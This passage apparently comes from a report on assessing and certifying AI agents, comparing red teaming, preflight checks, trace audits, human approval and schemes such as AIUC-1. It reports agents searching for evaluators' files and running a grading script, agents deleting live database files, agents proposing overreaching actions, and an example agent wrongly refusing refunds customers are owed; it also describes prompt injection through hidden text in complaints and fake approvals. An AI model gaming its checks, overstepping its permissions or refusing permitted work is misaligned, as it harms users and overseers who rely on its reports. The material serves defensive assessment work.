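At least one of the four services succeeded in 18 scenarios, and all four succeeded in 12 of these. In four others, only one service succeeded, in one run out of three. Such results depend partly on luck, because an attack that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). A certifier who relied on one service and three runs would therefore miss many flaws of this kind.

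For the other 28 scenarios, the tests don't establish whether the agents are secure. Zhou and colleagues take a failed attack to mean only that the violation was not demonstrated under the conditions tested. One of these scenarios, which is close to the refund agent, uses text in invoices or notes to try to make a shop's agent issue an unauthorised refund. The attack failed in all 12 runs, which by the formula above is still compatible with a success rate of up to 22%.

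The agents in the benchmark ran on GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are small, older models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Haiku 5.5, which came out in October 2026. Attacks would probably succeed less often against newer models, which would make it even harder to tell whether an agent is secure or the attacker is weak.

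The services also judge whether an attack worked. Zhou and colleagues recorded these verdicts separately, because the services use different criteria and a reply that sounds compliant does not prove that anything happened. They did not report how often the verdicts were right, so a certifier who buys one of these services should check its verdicts against the system's state, including verdicts that an attack failed.

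### Could a standard require red teaming?

Assessors applying the same standard should reach similar results, but red teams vary in skill and effort. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested models with attacks from an earlier public competition. With one query, models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested. With ten queries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. An agent could therefore pass or fail depending on how many queries the assessor tried.

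Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that people often compare attack success rates that measure different things. Claude Opus 5's 2.0% is a rate after 15 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77% is an average over individual attacks, so the two do not show which model is safer. Attackers' success rates have the same problem. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, report that Dreadnode's software succeeded about 85% of the time against Meta's Llama Scout. Its rate in GreyZone was 25.4%, but that test sought harmful actions from agents, while the Llama Scout test sought harmful text from a model.

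A standard can reduce these differences by setting a minimum effort. It could specify the attacker's access, the number of attempts and messages, the types of attack, the hours of skilled human work and the evidence that counts as success. GreyZone does some of this, which is why its four services are comparable. The certificate should state the effort used, because passing means only that the agent withstood that level of effort. The standard should also specify who does the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 acknowledges that the company ran most of the evaluations itself, which is reasonable for a developer's report but would not meet a certificate's requirement for independent testing.

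Attacks also lose their value as tests once developers know them. A developer can train a model to resist a published set, which will raise its score even if it remains vulnerable to other attacks. One response is to keep the test attacks secret. The standard could still list the types of attack and the pass mark, so that buyers can look up what the agent had to do to pass.

Another reply is to replace the attacks regularly. He and Zharmagambetov plan to update their results each quarter for this reason, and they give each developer the attacks that worked on its models, so new ones are needed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's public competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Replacing the attacks makes results from different dates harder to compare, since an agent tested in April faced different attacks from one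 tested in August. A certifier could limit this problem by also running each new set against a few older agents.

Cost is less of an obstacle to automated attacks than it used to be. At PyRIT's average speed in GreyZone, 300 runs would take about ten hours, and the attacking model would cost between $1.50 and $6. Dheekonda and colleagues say their software reduces weeks of an expert's work to hours, but they work for the company that makes it. These figures leave out the test environment and the programs that check the results, which someone has to build for each agent and which probably cost far more than the attacks.

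Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions this limit when it cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

### Which method finds which flaw first

Preflight assessment is usually quicker and cheaper for faults visible in the files, and red teaming is better for faults in the model's responses. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in a similar way. It uses fixed rules for known faults in known software, a language model to read the code of tools, and live attacks to test the agent's behaviour, where it says weaknesses appear only through interaction.

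| Flaw in the refund agent | Better method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The order-lookup package has no fixed version | Preflight | One line in the files reveals it, and no attack may work until the package changes |
| The email tool can write to any address | Preflight | The setting is visible, whereas a red team must first find an attack that uses it |
| The log omits approvals | Preflight | The log's fields reveal it, and the agent behaves normally |
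| The payment server accepts more than the declared limit | A test request to the server | The files may be wrong, and one request settles the matter |
| The agent obeys instructions hidden in a complaint | Red teaming | The result depends on the model |
| The agent believes a customer's made-up approval | Red teaming | It may happen only after several refusals |
| The agent refuses refunds that customers are owed | Neither | No permission is excessive and no attacker is involved |

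Doing the preflight assessment first also makes the red teaming more efficient. Zhu and Yang's method requires the sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's aim, and an assessor can work this out from the inventory. The inventory also shows where an attacker's text can enter and which harmful actions are possible. In the refund agent, text can enter through a new complaint or through the notes on earlier ones, and the attacker may want a wrongful refund or another customer's records, so there are four combinations to test.

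If the team divides 300 attempts equally, each combination gets 75, and no successes would give an upper bound of about 4% on each combination's success rate. Suppose the shop first acts on the preflight findings and has its software allow order lookups, notes and emails only for the customer who complained. The agent then cannot reach another customer's records, so the team can use all 300 attempts to test for wrongful refunds. Each of the two remaining combinations gets 150 attempts, and no successes would lower the bound to about 2%.

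Red-team findings can help the assessor in return. If the refund agent acts on a fake approval, the shop could try to train or instruct it to be more suspicious, but the team would have to attack it again to see whether that worked. Alternatively, the payment server could accept approvals only from an employee's own account. An assessor can check that rule in the server's settings, and it will hold however convincing a fake approval is.

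## What trace audits and human review add

To find out whether the refund agent refuses refunds that customers are owed, someone has to check how it handles ordinary complaints, by auditing its traces or reviewing its work. Auditors can also use live traces to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes in normal use.

### A trace audit, step by step

An agent can produce traces before launch. The shop could give the refund agent last month's real complaints while the payment and email tools record each request without carrying it out. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends complete trial runs in an environment as close as possible to the live one, with checks on the agent's final answer, the records it changed and the services it called. Trial runs are still limited because last month's customers can't answer the agent's questions, and the blocked payment tool has to return a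 made-up confirmation for the run to continue. Live traces avoid these problems, but a mistake in live use may cost somebody money.

The log needs the fields a preflight assessor looks for, including the approvals missing from the refund agent's log. It also needs the version of the configuration in use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety and security, adds that logs should leave out personal data where necessary. But removing too much would defeat the audit, since nobody can check a refund against an order without the order number.

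Missing logs can also skew a trace audit. *InfraBench* scheduled 648 runs of infrastructure agents, but only 515 had logs of the agent's actions, and one agent had a log for just 1 of its 36 runs. If logs go missing more often when a run crashes, an audit of the remaining runs will make the agent look better than it is.

Next, the auditor chooses which runs to read. A random sample shows how often the agent goes wrong, but the auditor will usually find more faults for the same effort with a targeted sample. The deployment checklist suggests automatic alerts for signs such as unusual sequences of tool calls or repeated failed steps, and a way to match users' complaints to traces.

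An auditor who combines the two kinds of sample has to weight the results. Suppose the refund agent handles 2,000 complaints in a month and alerts flag 100 of them. The auditor reads all 100 and finds 12 wrong decisions, then reads a random 190 of the other 1,900 and finds 2. Each run in the random sample represents ten, so the estimate for the month is

12 + 2 × 10 = 32 wrong decisions, or 1.6%.

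Pooling the samples would give 14 out of 290, or 4.8%, which is three times too high. The estimate is rough because the random sample contained only two wrong decisions. The true total could plausibly be between about 15 and a little over 80. The estimate applies to that month's customers and to the version of the agent that served them.

An auditor can decide whether a run failed by checking the final state of the systems involved, reading the trace, or doing both. *InfraBench* did both, and the two methods found different problems. Its final-state checks passed 91.5% of the time when they tested whether a repair worked, 80.9% when they tested whether it would last, and 38.9% when they tested whether the agent had cleaned up afterwards, though the cleanup checks came from only two tasks. A failure to clean up is easy to miss in a trace, because the trace has no entry for a step the agent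 never took.

A language model also reviewed the logged commands, and the researchers report that 27 of 16,511 were flagged. Three were destructive, including one that deleted live database files the agent was supposed to repair. In 22 others, agents searched for the evaluators' files, and one agent ran the grading script. A check of only the final state could pass a run like that.

After finding a failed run, the auditor has to locate the mistake, which may have happened long before its effects appeared. The deployment checklist gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that becomes visible only at step 50. The auditor then has to explain the mistake. If the refund agent wrongly refused a refund, it may have misread its instructions, or the order lookup may have returned the wrong delivery date. The shop can test an explanation by correcting the suspected cause and rerunning the agent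 from that point. It should do this several times, because results vary between runs.

### When the test of success is wrong

All of this depends on a reliable test of success. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (October 2026) traces inflated benchmark scores to a mistake in timing. The study tested four agents on retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers and change records in a database. To score a run, the benchmark's software compares the agent's database with the one a correct solution would produce. The software creates the correct version by resetting the same database and replaying the solution in it, and it never restores the agent's version.

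This fault doesn't affect the benchmark's own score, because its software records the agent's result before the reset. But the researcher's test software scored each run again after it had ended. By then the database held the correct solution, so nearly every run passed, and even an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

The researcher corrected the scores without running the agents again, by replaying their recorded tool calls on a clean database. All 33,402 results matched the recorded ones. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, and each agent lost between 24 and 34 percentage points.

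| Agent | Faulty score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

The error was not uniform, so it also affected comparisons. DeepSeek's agent fell from first place to third.

The failures that the faulty scoring missed matter even more to an auditor than the ranking does. The corrected scores imply that 1,491 of the 4,320 runs failed, but the faulty scoring marked only 247 of those as failures. An auditor who investigated only the runs marked as failures would have missed the other 1,244.

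Another fault remained after the correction. The benchmark accepts a reply if the required number appears inside a longer number, so a reply promising a $600 refund could pass a test that looks for 60.

An auditor can catch many such faults by running the scorer on cases with known answers. A run in which the agent does nothing should fail, and the correct solution should pass. Scoring a run twice should give the same verdict and leave the records unchanged. The study's eight checks of this kind detected 54 of 57 planted faults, although the same researcher designed both the checks and the faults. None of the checks caught the problem with longer numbers.

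It may also be hard to say what the refund agent should have decided. Two employees could disagree about whether a scratched kettle counts as damaged, so the auditor should have two people judge the same sample of runs and should report how often they agree.

### Can software find the decisive mistake?

Reading long traces is slow, so auditors will want a language model to do some of it. Zhao and colleagues tested how well models can locate a mistake, using 126 failed runs in which people had marked the decisive step. Each model was given the whole run, with long steps cut to 1,500 characters, and tried to identify the decisive step.

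| Method | Decisive step named first | Decisive step in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.5% | 75.4% |
| Best method without a language model | 21.1% | 61.4% |
| Random choice | 11.9% | 34.6% |

GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven models in the main test, though its small lead over the next three could be due to chance. In separate tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%, so newer models did not help much. Giving the models one step at a time, or asking them to repeatedly halve the search range, rarely helped either.

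An auditor who copied a model's first answer into a report would therefore name the wrong step at least half the time. The model is more useful for suggesting where a person should start reading, since the right step was usually among its top three answers. Some answers counted as wrong may point to real mistakes, because a run can contain several mistakes and the answer key marks only one.

Results could be worse on real work. A random choice would be right 11.9% of the time if a typical run had about eight steps, but agents fixing software problems often take more than 40, according to the deployment checklist. The models in this test were also given runs that had definitely failed, while an auditor has to find the failed runs first.

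### Early warning

A monitor that recognised a failing run early enough could alert an employee before the agent did any harm. Zhao and colleagues tested this on two sets of runs, one of coding agents (SWE-Gym) and one of customer-service agents (τ-bench). They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Their most detailed model, which used the structure and size of a run, had these scores:

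| Runs | First 25% of the run | First 50% | First 75% | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, 376 coding runs | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.819 |
| τ-bench, 660 customer-service runs | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.644 | 0.665 |

No method reached the researchers' threshold of 0.70 on τ-bench at any point in the run. The refund agent's work is much closer to τ-bench than to coding, so the weaker τ-bench result is more relevant.

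The SWE-Gym result is also less useful than it looks, because the 25% point depends on a run's final length, which a live monitor cannot determine in advance. The size of the first quarter therefore indicates how long the whole run will be, and failed runs in SWE-Gym tended to be shorter. A model that used little more than the size of the run scored 0.794 after the first 25%.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) identifies another problem with monitors, which can score well by recognising hard tasks even if they cannot tell which runs are failing. In its example, an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a risk of 0.1, and every run of the second a risk of 0.9, has an AUC of 0.90 across the 20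 runs. Within either task it does no better than chance, because all ten attempts get the same score.

When the comparison was limited to runs of the same task by the same model, monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55 early in the run. Scores improved later in some sets of runs, for example to 0.65 after 20 turns with older Llama models. In simulations, stopping runs early saved enough computing to be worthwhile only when the score reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

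A warning too weak to justify abandoning a run might still be reason enough to ask an employee to look at it. It could also help an auditor choose which traces to read. But an assessor should not assume that a monitor will catch a failure in time.

### Three kinds of human review

People can approve an agent's design before launch, approve its actions during a run, or check a sample of its finished work.

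A design reviewer can question assumptions that a scanner does not check, such as whether the shop should let an agent refuse refunds at all and whether its 30-day policy gives customers everything the law requires. However, the reviewer cannot see how the agent will behave and may not read a large configuration carefully. Their approval of the design therefore doesn't show how much of it they understood.

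Of the three, only approving actions can stop a particular payment, and only if software enforces the rule. Qi and colleagues pair it with a way for a person to take over the run. Even enforced approval can miss harm that builds up over several actions, such as when different employees approve ten small refunds to the same customer.

The reviewer's workload affects how useful an approval is. Suppose an employee has to approve 50 refunds a day. Two minutes might be enough to look at each order and a photo of the damage, but 50 of these reviews would take an hour and 40 minutes. If the employee spent eight seconds on each instead, all 50 would take less than seven minutes, and the configuration would look the same.

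Reviewing finished work happens too late to stop a payment, but the reviewer can take more time and compare runs, which makes patterns easier to notice. For example, the agent may refuse customers who write in broken English more often than others. The shop can also choose a sample size that its staff can handle.

Tired or hurried reviewers will still miss faults, and the auditor can measure how often by adding runs with known faults. If reviewers catch 15 of 20 planted faults, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real ones, provided the real ones are no harder to spot. The earlier estimate of 32 wrong decisions would then rise to about 43 (32 ÷ 0.75).

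### Why "ask me first" is a weak safeguard

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2026 that tested whether people make better decisions if they set rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the agent proposed reading private messages and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

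One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group wrote a policy before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approve each action | Automatic decisions | User-written policy |
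|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per participant | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The policies blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action and 14.5 points less than automatic decisions, after adjustment for differences between actions and their order. Only the first gap remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The "automatic" group is also a poor test of automation, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant.

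The policies did little because participants mostly put off deciding what to allow. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when the agent asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 and only 15 ran automatically. Every request to read private information was overreach, so choosing "never" for these requests would have blocked them all without affecting the agent's work, but only 10 of the 35 participants did so.

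It is less clear why this group approved so much. They saw a request only if they had chosen "ask", so some of the people most likely to refuse may have already chosen "never". That could raise the approval rate among the remaining requests, but it cannot explain why the group blocked less overreach in total. The participants were also members of the public in a simulation that took about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake. Trained employees might do better, but they might also do worse after a thousand requests, and Yan did not measure fatigue.

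An assessor should therefore not treat every policy or approval step as a barrier. A "never" rule that software enforces can support a claim that the agent lacks a capability, but an "ask" rule supports only the claim that a person gets a chance to refuse. Even the participants who reviewed every action approved 40% of the overreach, spending about eight seconds on each decision.

Enforcement also needs checking. Yan separately tested a model that sorts tools into categories so software can apply rules to them. The model failed to block 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have covered.

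To give credit for an approval step, the assessor needs evidence of how people use it: how many requests each reviewer gets, how long they spend, and how often they refuse test requests that they should refuse. Reviewers' confidence is not enough, because participants in all three of Yan's groups felt highly in control, including the group that blocked the least.

### The four methods compared

In the table, human review counts as evidence for an assessor. Cost and repeatability vary with the agent, so the table's entries for them are rough judgements.

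| | Preflight assessment | Red teaming | Trace audit | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor sees | Files and settings | Responses to chosen attacks | Records of trial or live runs | People's decisions on a design, an action or finished work |
| Claim supported | A safeguard is present, a capability is absent or harm is capped | A violation is possible, or attacks of a stated kind and effort seldom work | How often the agent failed in a stated set of runs | A person accepted the design, action or result |
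| Typical misses | How the agent uses its permissions | Untried attacks and ordinary mistakes | Unlogged events, rare failures and failures that the test of success passes | Hurried approvals and harm spread over many actions |
| Cost | Low, apart from checking false alarms | Low for automated attacks, high for the test environment | Moderate, mostly for reading traces and judging success | Low for a design, but rises with every action or run reviewed |
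| Repeatability | High for fixed rules, low for judgements of need | Low unless the standard fixes the effort | High for replaying records, lower for explaining failures | Low unless reviewers share criteria and test cases |
| When the result goes out of date | When the configuration changes | When the configuration changes or new attacks appear | When the configuration or the mix of tasks changes | Design approval: when the design changes. Action approval: after that action. Sampled work: as for a trace audit |

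## Certificates for agents that exist or have been proposed

The online shop could already seek a certificate or a public listing under three schemes. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the shop manages AI, the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI publishes information about the shop's controls, and AIUC-1 covers the refund agent itself. The schemes differ most in how closely anyone examines the agent and in who checks the assessors.

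### Three schemes and one set of guidance

An organisation that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate goes through a two-stage audit, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The certifier first reviews the documents and design of the organisation's AI management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with annual audits to maintain it. An auditor might look at the refund agent to see whether the shop followed its own approval procedure, but the standard sets no maximum rate of wrongful refunds.

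The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud computing and AI. Its STAR (Security, Trust, Assurance and Risk) Registry is a public list of providers, and STAR for AI extends it to AI. At the first level, a company publishes its own answers to a questionnaire about its AI controls. The second level also requires an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that organisations on the registry with an AIUC-1 certificate can add an AIUC-1 "trustmark" to their listing. The trustmark makes certified vendors easier to find but seems to involve no further assessment.

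AIUC-1 is the only one of the three written specifically for agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. The security executive Lenny Zeltser describes it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* as a framework of more than 50 controls that outside auditors check.

Companies often mention a fourth document alongside these, the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It groups the work of managing AI risk under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Zeltser points out that it is guidance with no direct route to certification. The shop can say it follows the framework, but NIST offers no certificate to prove it.

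| | ISO/IEC 42001 | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An organisation's AI management system | An organisation's AI controls | An agent and the controls around it | An organisation's management of AI risk |
| Evidence | Documents, and signs that the system works in practice | The company's answers, plus an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate at the second level | Documents, technical safeguards and tests | None required |
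| Must the agent reach a set level of performance? | No | No | Not for every control, since documents can satisfy some | No |
| Who assesses | A certification body | The company, plus a certification body at the second level | An outside auditor, with AIUC running the technical tests | Nobody, unless the company chooses to |
| Who accredits the assessor | An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the US | Nobody at the first level, as for ISO/IEC 42001 at the second | AIUC | Nobody |
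| How often the text changes | ISO reviews its standards at least every five years | When the Alliance revises its controls | Every quarter | No regular cycle; version 1.0 dates from 2023 |

The ISO/IEC 42001 entry in the table applies to certificates from accredited certifiers. ISO does not require accreditation, so a buyer should check who, if anyone, accredited the certifier.

### What AIUC-1 examines

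AIUC-1 has six domains: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. An assessor could check some of what they cover by reading the configuration, but much of it depends on how the agent behaves. For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

| Domain | What the configuration can show | What needs a test or other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Order lookups reach only the complaining customer's records | Whether replies disclose personal data the agent may legitimately read |
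| Security | Software blocks tools outside the agent's role | How often prompt injection succeeds |
| Safety | A filter for harmful replies is switched on | How many harmful replies get past it |
| Reliability | The payment server enforces a cap | How often the agent invents a returns policy |
| Accountability | The log has a field for approvals | Whether staff follow the plan for a failure |
| Society | The agent has no tool for running code | Whether it gives a customer advice on hacking |

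The examples illustrate why a pass in one domain can be based on two quite different kinds of evidence. They are not quoted from AIUC-1's controls.

Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing for the safety and society domains, because those domains depend on judgement and their requirements can be met with documents alone.

KPMG reports that its agent platform aIQ Capture went through more than 900 technical tests for its AIUC-1 certificate, covering invented facts, high-risk subjects, content safety, prompt injection and other scenarios. A buyer would want to know how many tests the platform failed and how many failures would have prevented certification. Even a perfect result would leave some uncertainty. For example, if the platform passed 225 independent tests on each of four subjects, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 1.3% on each subject's failure rate.

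The certificate also depends on what the vendor submits. According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 does not define an "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools, data and setting. The shop could submit a refund agent without an email tool and elsewhere use a version that has one. Zeltser therefore tells buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

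### How a vendor gets and keeps an AIUC-1 certificate

Schellman, a US audit firm, says the usual assessment takes about four to eight weeks. The assessment begins with a decision about which agents to include. A company with many agents typically starts with those with the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the most serious consequences if they fail.

AIUC's team then works with the company to find and fix gaps, gathering policies, technical documents, testing procedures and evidence of safeguards. In Zeltser's account, AIUC runs the technical tests, while the auditor collects evidence and writes the report. AIUC then issues the certificate. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, the British standards body's page for its version of the service, similarly describes adversarial testing combined with a structured audit.

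To keep the certificate, the vendor undergoes an audit every year, and AIUC repeats technical tests each quarter in between. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A buyer who looked only at the certificate would miss any worse results since that audit.

The standard also changes every quarter, according to *AIUC-1*, a wiki page on the scheme at ai-era.pages.dev. The update for the second quarter of 2026 covered MCP security, agent permissions and third-party risk, which a preflight assessor also examines. Quarterly updates can address new attacks much sooner than a five-year review would, but two agents certified six months apart may have met different requirements. A buyer comparing them therefore needs to know the version of the standard as well as the date.

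### Who checks the assessor?

AIUC accredits the firms that audit against its standard, AIUC-1. According to Sensiba, a US accounting firm, an audit firm receives provisional accreditation while AIUC observes it carrying out an assessment, known as a "witness audit", and full accreditation once that audit is complete. This is a reasonable check on whether a firm can do the work, but it is not accreditation by an outside authority, and Zeltser says that AIUC-1's status as a standard rests on AIUC's own word. For ISO/IEC 42001, certifiers can be accredited by a body independent of the standard's publisher. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against AIUC-1, had earlier become the first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier accredited by ANAB, which is separate from both Schellman and ISO.

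Vendors also choose their own auditors. Zeltser worries that auditors competing for repeat business may examine evidence less closely, as critics say has happened with SOC 2, a widely used report by accountants on a service company's controls. The Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement* links to a similar warning from accountants that "fast and easy" SOC work may sacrifice quality and objectivity.

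The most serious criticism of AIUC is that it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites another commentator, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC could lose both a certification customer and an insurance customer by making a strict decision. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated.

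AIUC's help with fixing gaps adds to the problem, because its testers may later judge work that their colleagues recommended. For this reason, ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars those bodies from consulting on them. The rule does not apply to AIUC, which certifies agents, but a buyer could reasonably expect a similar separation.

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives the company a reason to be strict, because it loses money when a certified agent causes an insured loss. The rating agencies did not insure the bonds they rated, so this is a real difference. There is also a respectable precedent, which Trout and colleagues mention in their insurance study: insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity. (Trout himself works for AIUC.)

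The founders' argument is stronger the more of the loss AIUC bears, because that gives it an incentive to be strict. Suppose passing a weak agent would earn AIUC $20,000 in fees and premiums but add $100,000 to expected claims. AIUC would lose money if it paid more than a fifth of those claims, but would profit if other insurers covered nearly all of them. The incentive is also absent when a certified agent has no AIUC insurance, or when the harm never leads to a claim, as when a customer wrongly refused a $60 refund gives up. The argument is therefore a better reason to trust AIUC about large insured losses than about the agent's general conduct.

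### The partnership with the accountants

In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the two organisations call their joint offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). One offering can therefore cover both a vendor's general controls and its agent.

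*A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article on accountants as assessors of AI, argues for involving accountants because they already have rules on independence and a licensing system to enforce them. An accountant who performs a SOC 2 examination must be independent of the company being examined, and the AICPA's ethics committee clarified the independence rules for this kind of work, effective June 2026. The partnership brings more agent assessments into a profession that already had these rules.

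The partnership may well make the auditors more independent of the vendors, but it does not answer the main criticism of AIUC. The rules concern the accountant's relationship with the client, and AIUC keeps an interest in the outcome if it still tests the agent, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. The partnership also does not seem to have replaced accreditation under AIUC's own scheme. About two weeks after the announcement, Sensiba (2026) reported that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor.

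### A certificate tied to an operating envelope

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a "Trust Certificate" that would combine a description of an agent's limits with the results of simulated runs. The limits make up the agent's operating envelope, which has five parts:

E = (Π, Σ, Φ, Γ, Λ).

| Part | Tuan and Sanyal's financial compliance agent | The refund agent |
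|---|---|---|
| Permissions (Π) | Flag suspicious activity and file reports, but not approve loans | Look up orders, pay refunds and send emails |
| Domain (Σ) | Money laundering, identity checks and sanctions | Orders and returns |
| Safety properties (Φ) | Never tell a customer about a report filed on them | Never send one customer's records to another |
| Rules (Γ) | US financial regulations | Consumer law and the 30-day policy |
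| Autonomy (Λ) | Acts within limits and refers uncertain cases to a person | Acts alone up to $100 |

The autonomy scale has four levels. At the first, the agent only makes recommendations. At the second, it makes a plan and a person approves it. The compliance agent is at the third level. At the fourth, an agent acts on its own within the envelope and reports afterwards. Higher levels require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark.

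Most of the envelope comes from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, concepts, regulations and measures. The permissions, for example, come from the authority the ontology gives the agent's role. A preflight assessor would still have to compare that authority with the live permissions.

Software would then generate test scenarios from the same ontology. Each regulation would get at least two, one where the agent should apply the rule correctly and one where it should detect and reject a violation. If a rule contains a number, the software would also generate cases just below and above it. For the 30-day policy, these might be refund requests on day 29 and day 31. Other scenarios would test business calculations or simulate attacks, such as prompt injection or a request for an action outside the agent's role.

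A language model judges the results, and the share of scenarios passed determines the verdict:

- **Approved:** at least 95%. The agent can go into use.
- **Conditional:** at least 80% but below 95%. An authorised person has to review it first.
- **Rejected:** below 80%. The software blocks deployment.

The certificate records the envelope, scenarios, results, verdict and date. A digital signature ties it to particular versions of the agent's code, model and ontology.

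The safety properties are supposed to hold in every run, but the verdict depends on an overall pass rate. An agent that passed 29 of 30 scenarios would score 96.7% and be approved, even if it had emailed a customer's records to a stranger in the thirtieth. A standard based on this proposal should disqualify any agent that breaches a safety property. The small number of scenarios also makes the pass rate imprecise. Even if the 30 scenarios were independent samples of the agent's work, its true pass rate could be as low as about 85%, at 95% confidence.

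Tuan and Sanyal tested an agent at a Vietnamese bank in "shadow mode", where it processed real cases without its decisions taking effect. The agent handled 27 customer applications correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An assessor reading the configuration might have found that rule but could easily have overlooked its effect.

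### The pilot tested the tests

The pilot compared four ways of generating scenarios, so it did not establish whether certified agents are safer than others. A language model wrote the scenarios for financial technology, insurance and healthcare in the US, and for banking and insurance in Vietnam. Each method produced three sets of 30 scenarios for each of these five areas, for a total of 1,800 across the four methods.

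Tuan and Sanyal measured coverage against 125 regulatory requirements, 25 for each area. A requirement counted as covered if at least one scenario tested it. They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions to see how many the scenarios would expose.

| Information given to the model that wrote the tests | Requirements covered | Planted faults detected in runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role and industry | 41% | 48% |
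| Five invented types of user, crossed with six kinds of scenario | 33% | 53% |
| Passages of text from the ontology | 45% | 57% |
| The structured ontology | 48% | 40% |

The structured ontology covered 48.3% of requirements, compared with 33.1% for the method based on invented users (personas), and the difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This result held when two other models wrote scenarios, bringing the total to 5,400. But the ontology was not shown to cover more than plain prompting, which used only the role and industry (corrected p = 0.243), or unstructured passages from the same ontology (corrected p = 1.0). A certifier therefore has little reason yet to use a structured ontology just to improve coverage.

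The ontology's scenarios detected the fewest planted faults when the agent ran, although Tuan and Sanyal found no significant differences between the methods. About 55% of the faults had a scenario that should have exposed them, but only 40% were detected when the agent ran. A list of the rules a test suite covers can therefore make the suite look more effective than it is.

Coverage also fell far short of the proposal's requirement that a valid certificate have scenarios for at least 95% of the applicable regulations, which means 24 of the 25 in each area. The ontology method averaged about 12, and fewer than 15 even in healthcare, its best area. No agent in the pilot met this threshold or the separate 95% pass mark for approval. Tuan and Sanyal say they have not yet calibrated the pass marks against real incidents.

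Independent replication would help, because Tuan founded the company that develops the platform behind the proposal and designed both the ontology and the checklist of requirements. In addition, one model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged all the scenarios, including those it had written. Much of the system is still only a design, including the software that would run the scenarios and block rejected agents.

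### Labels from self-published schemes

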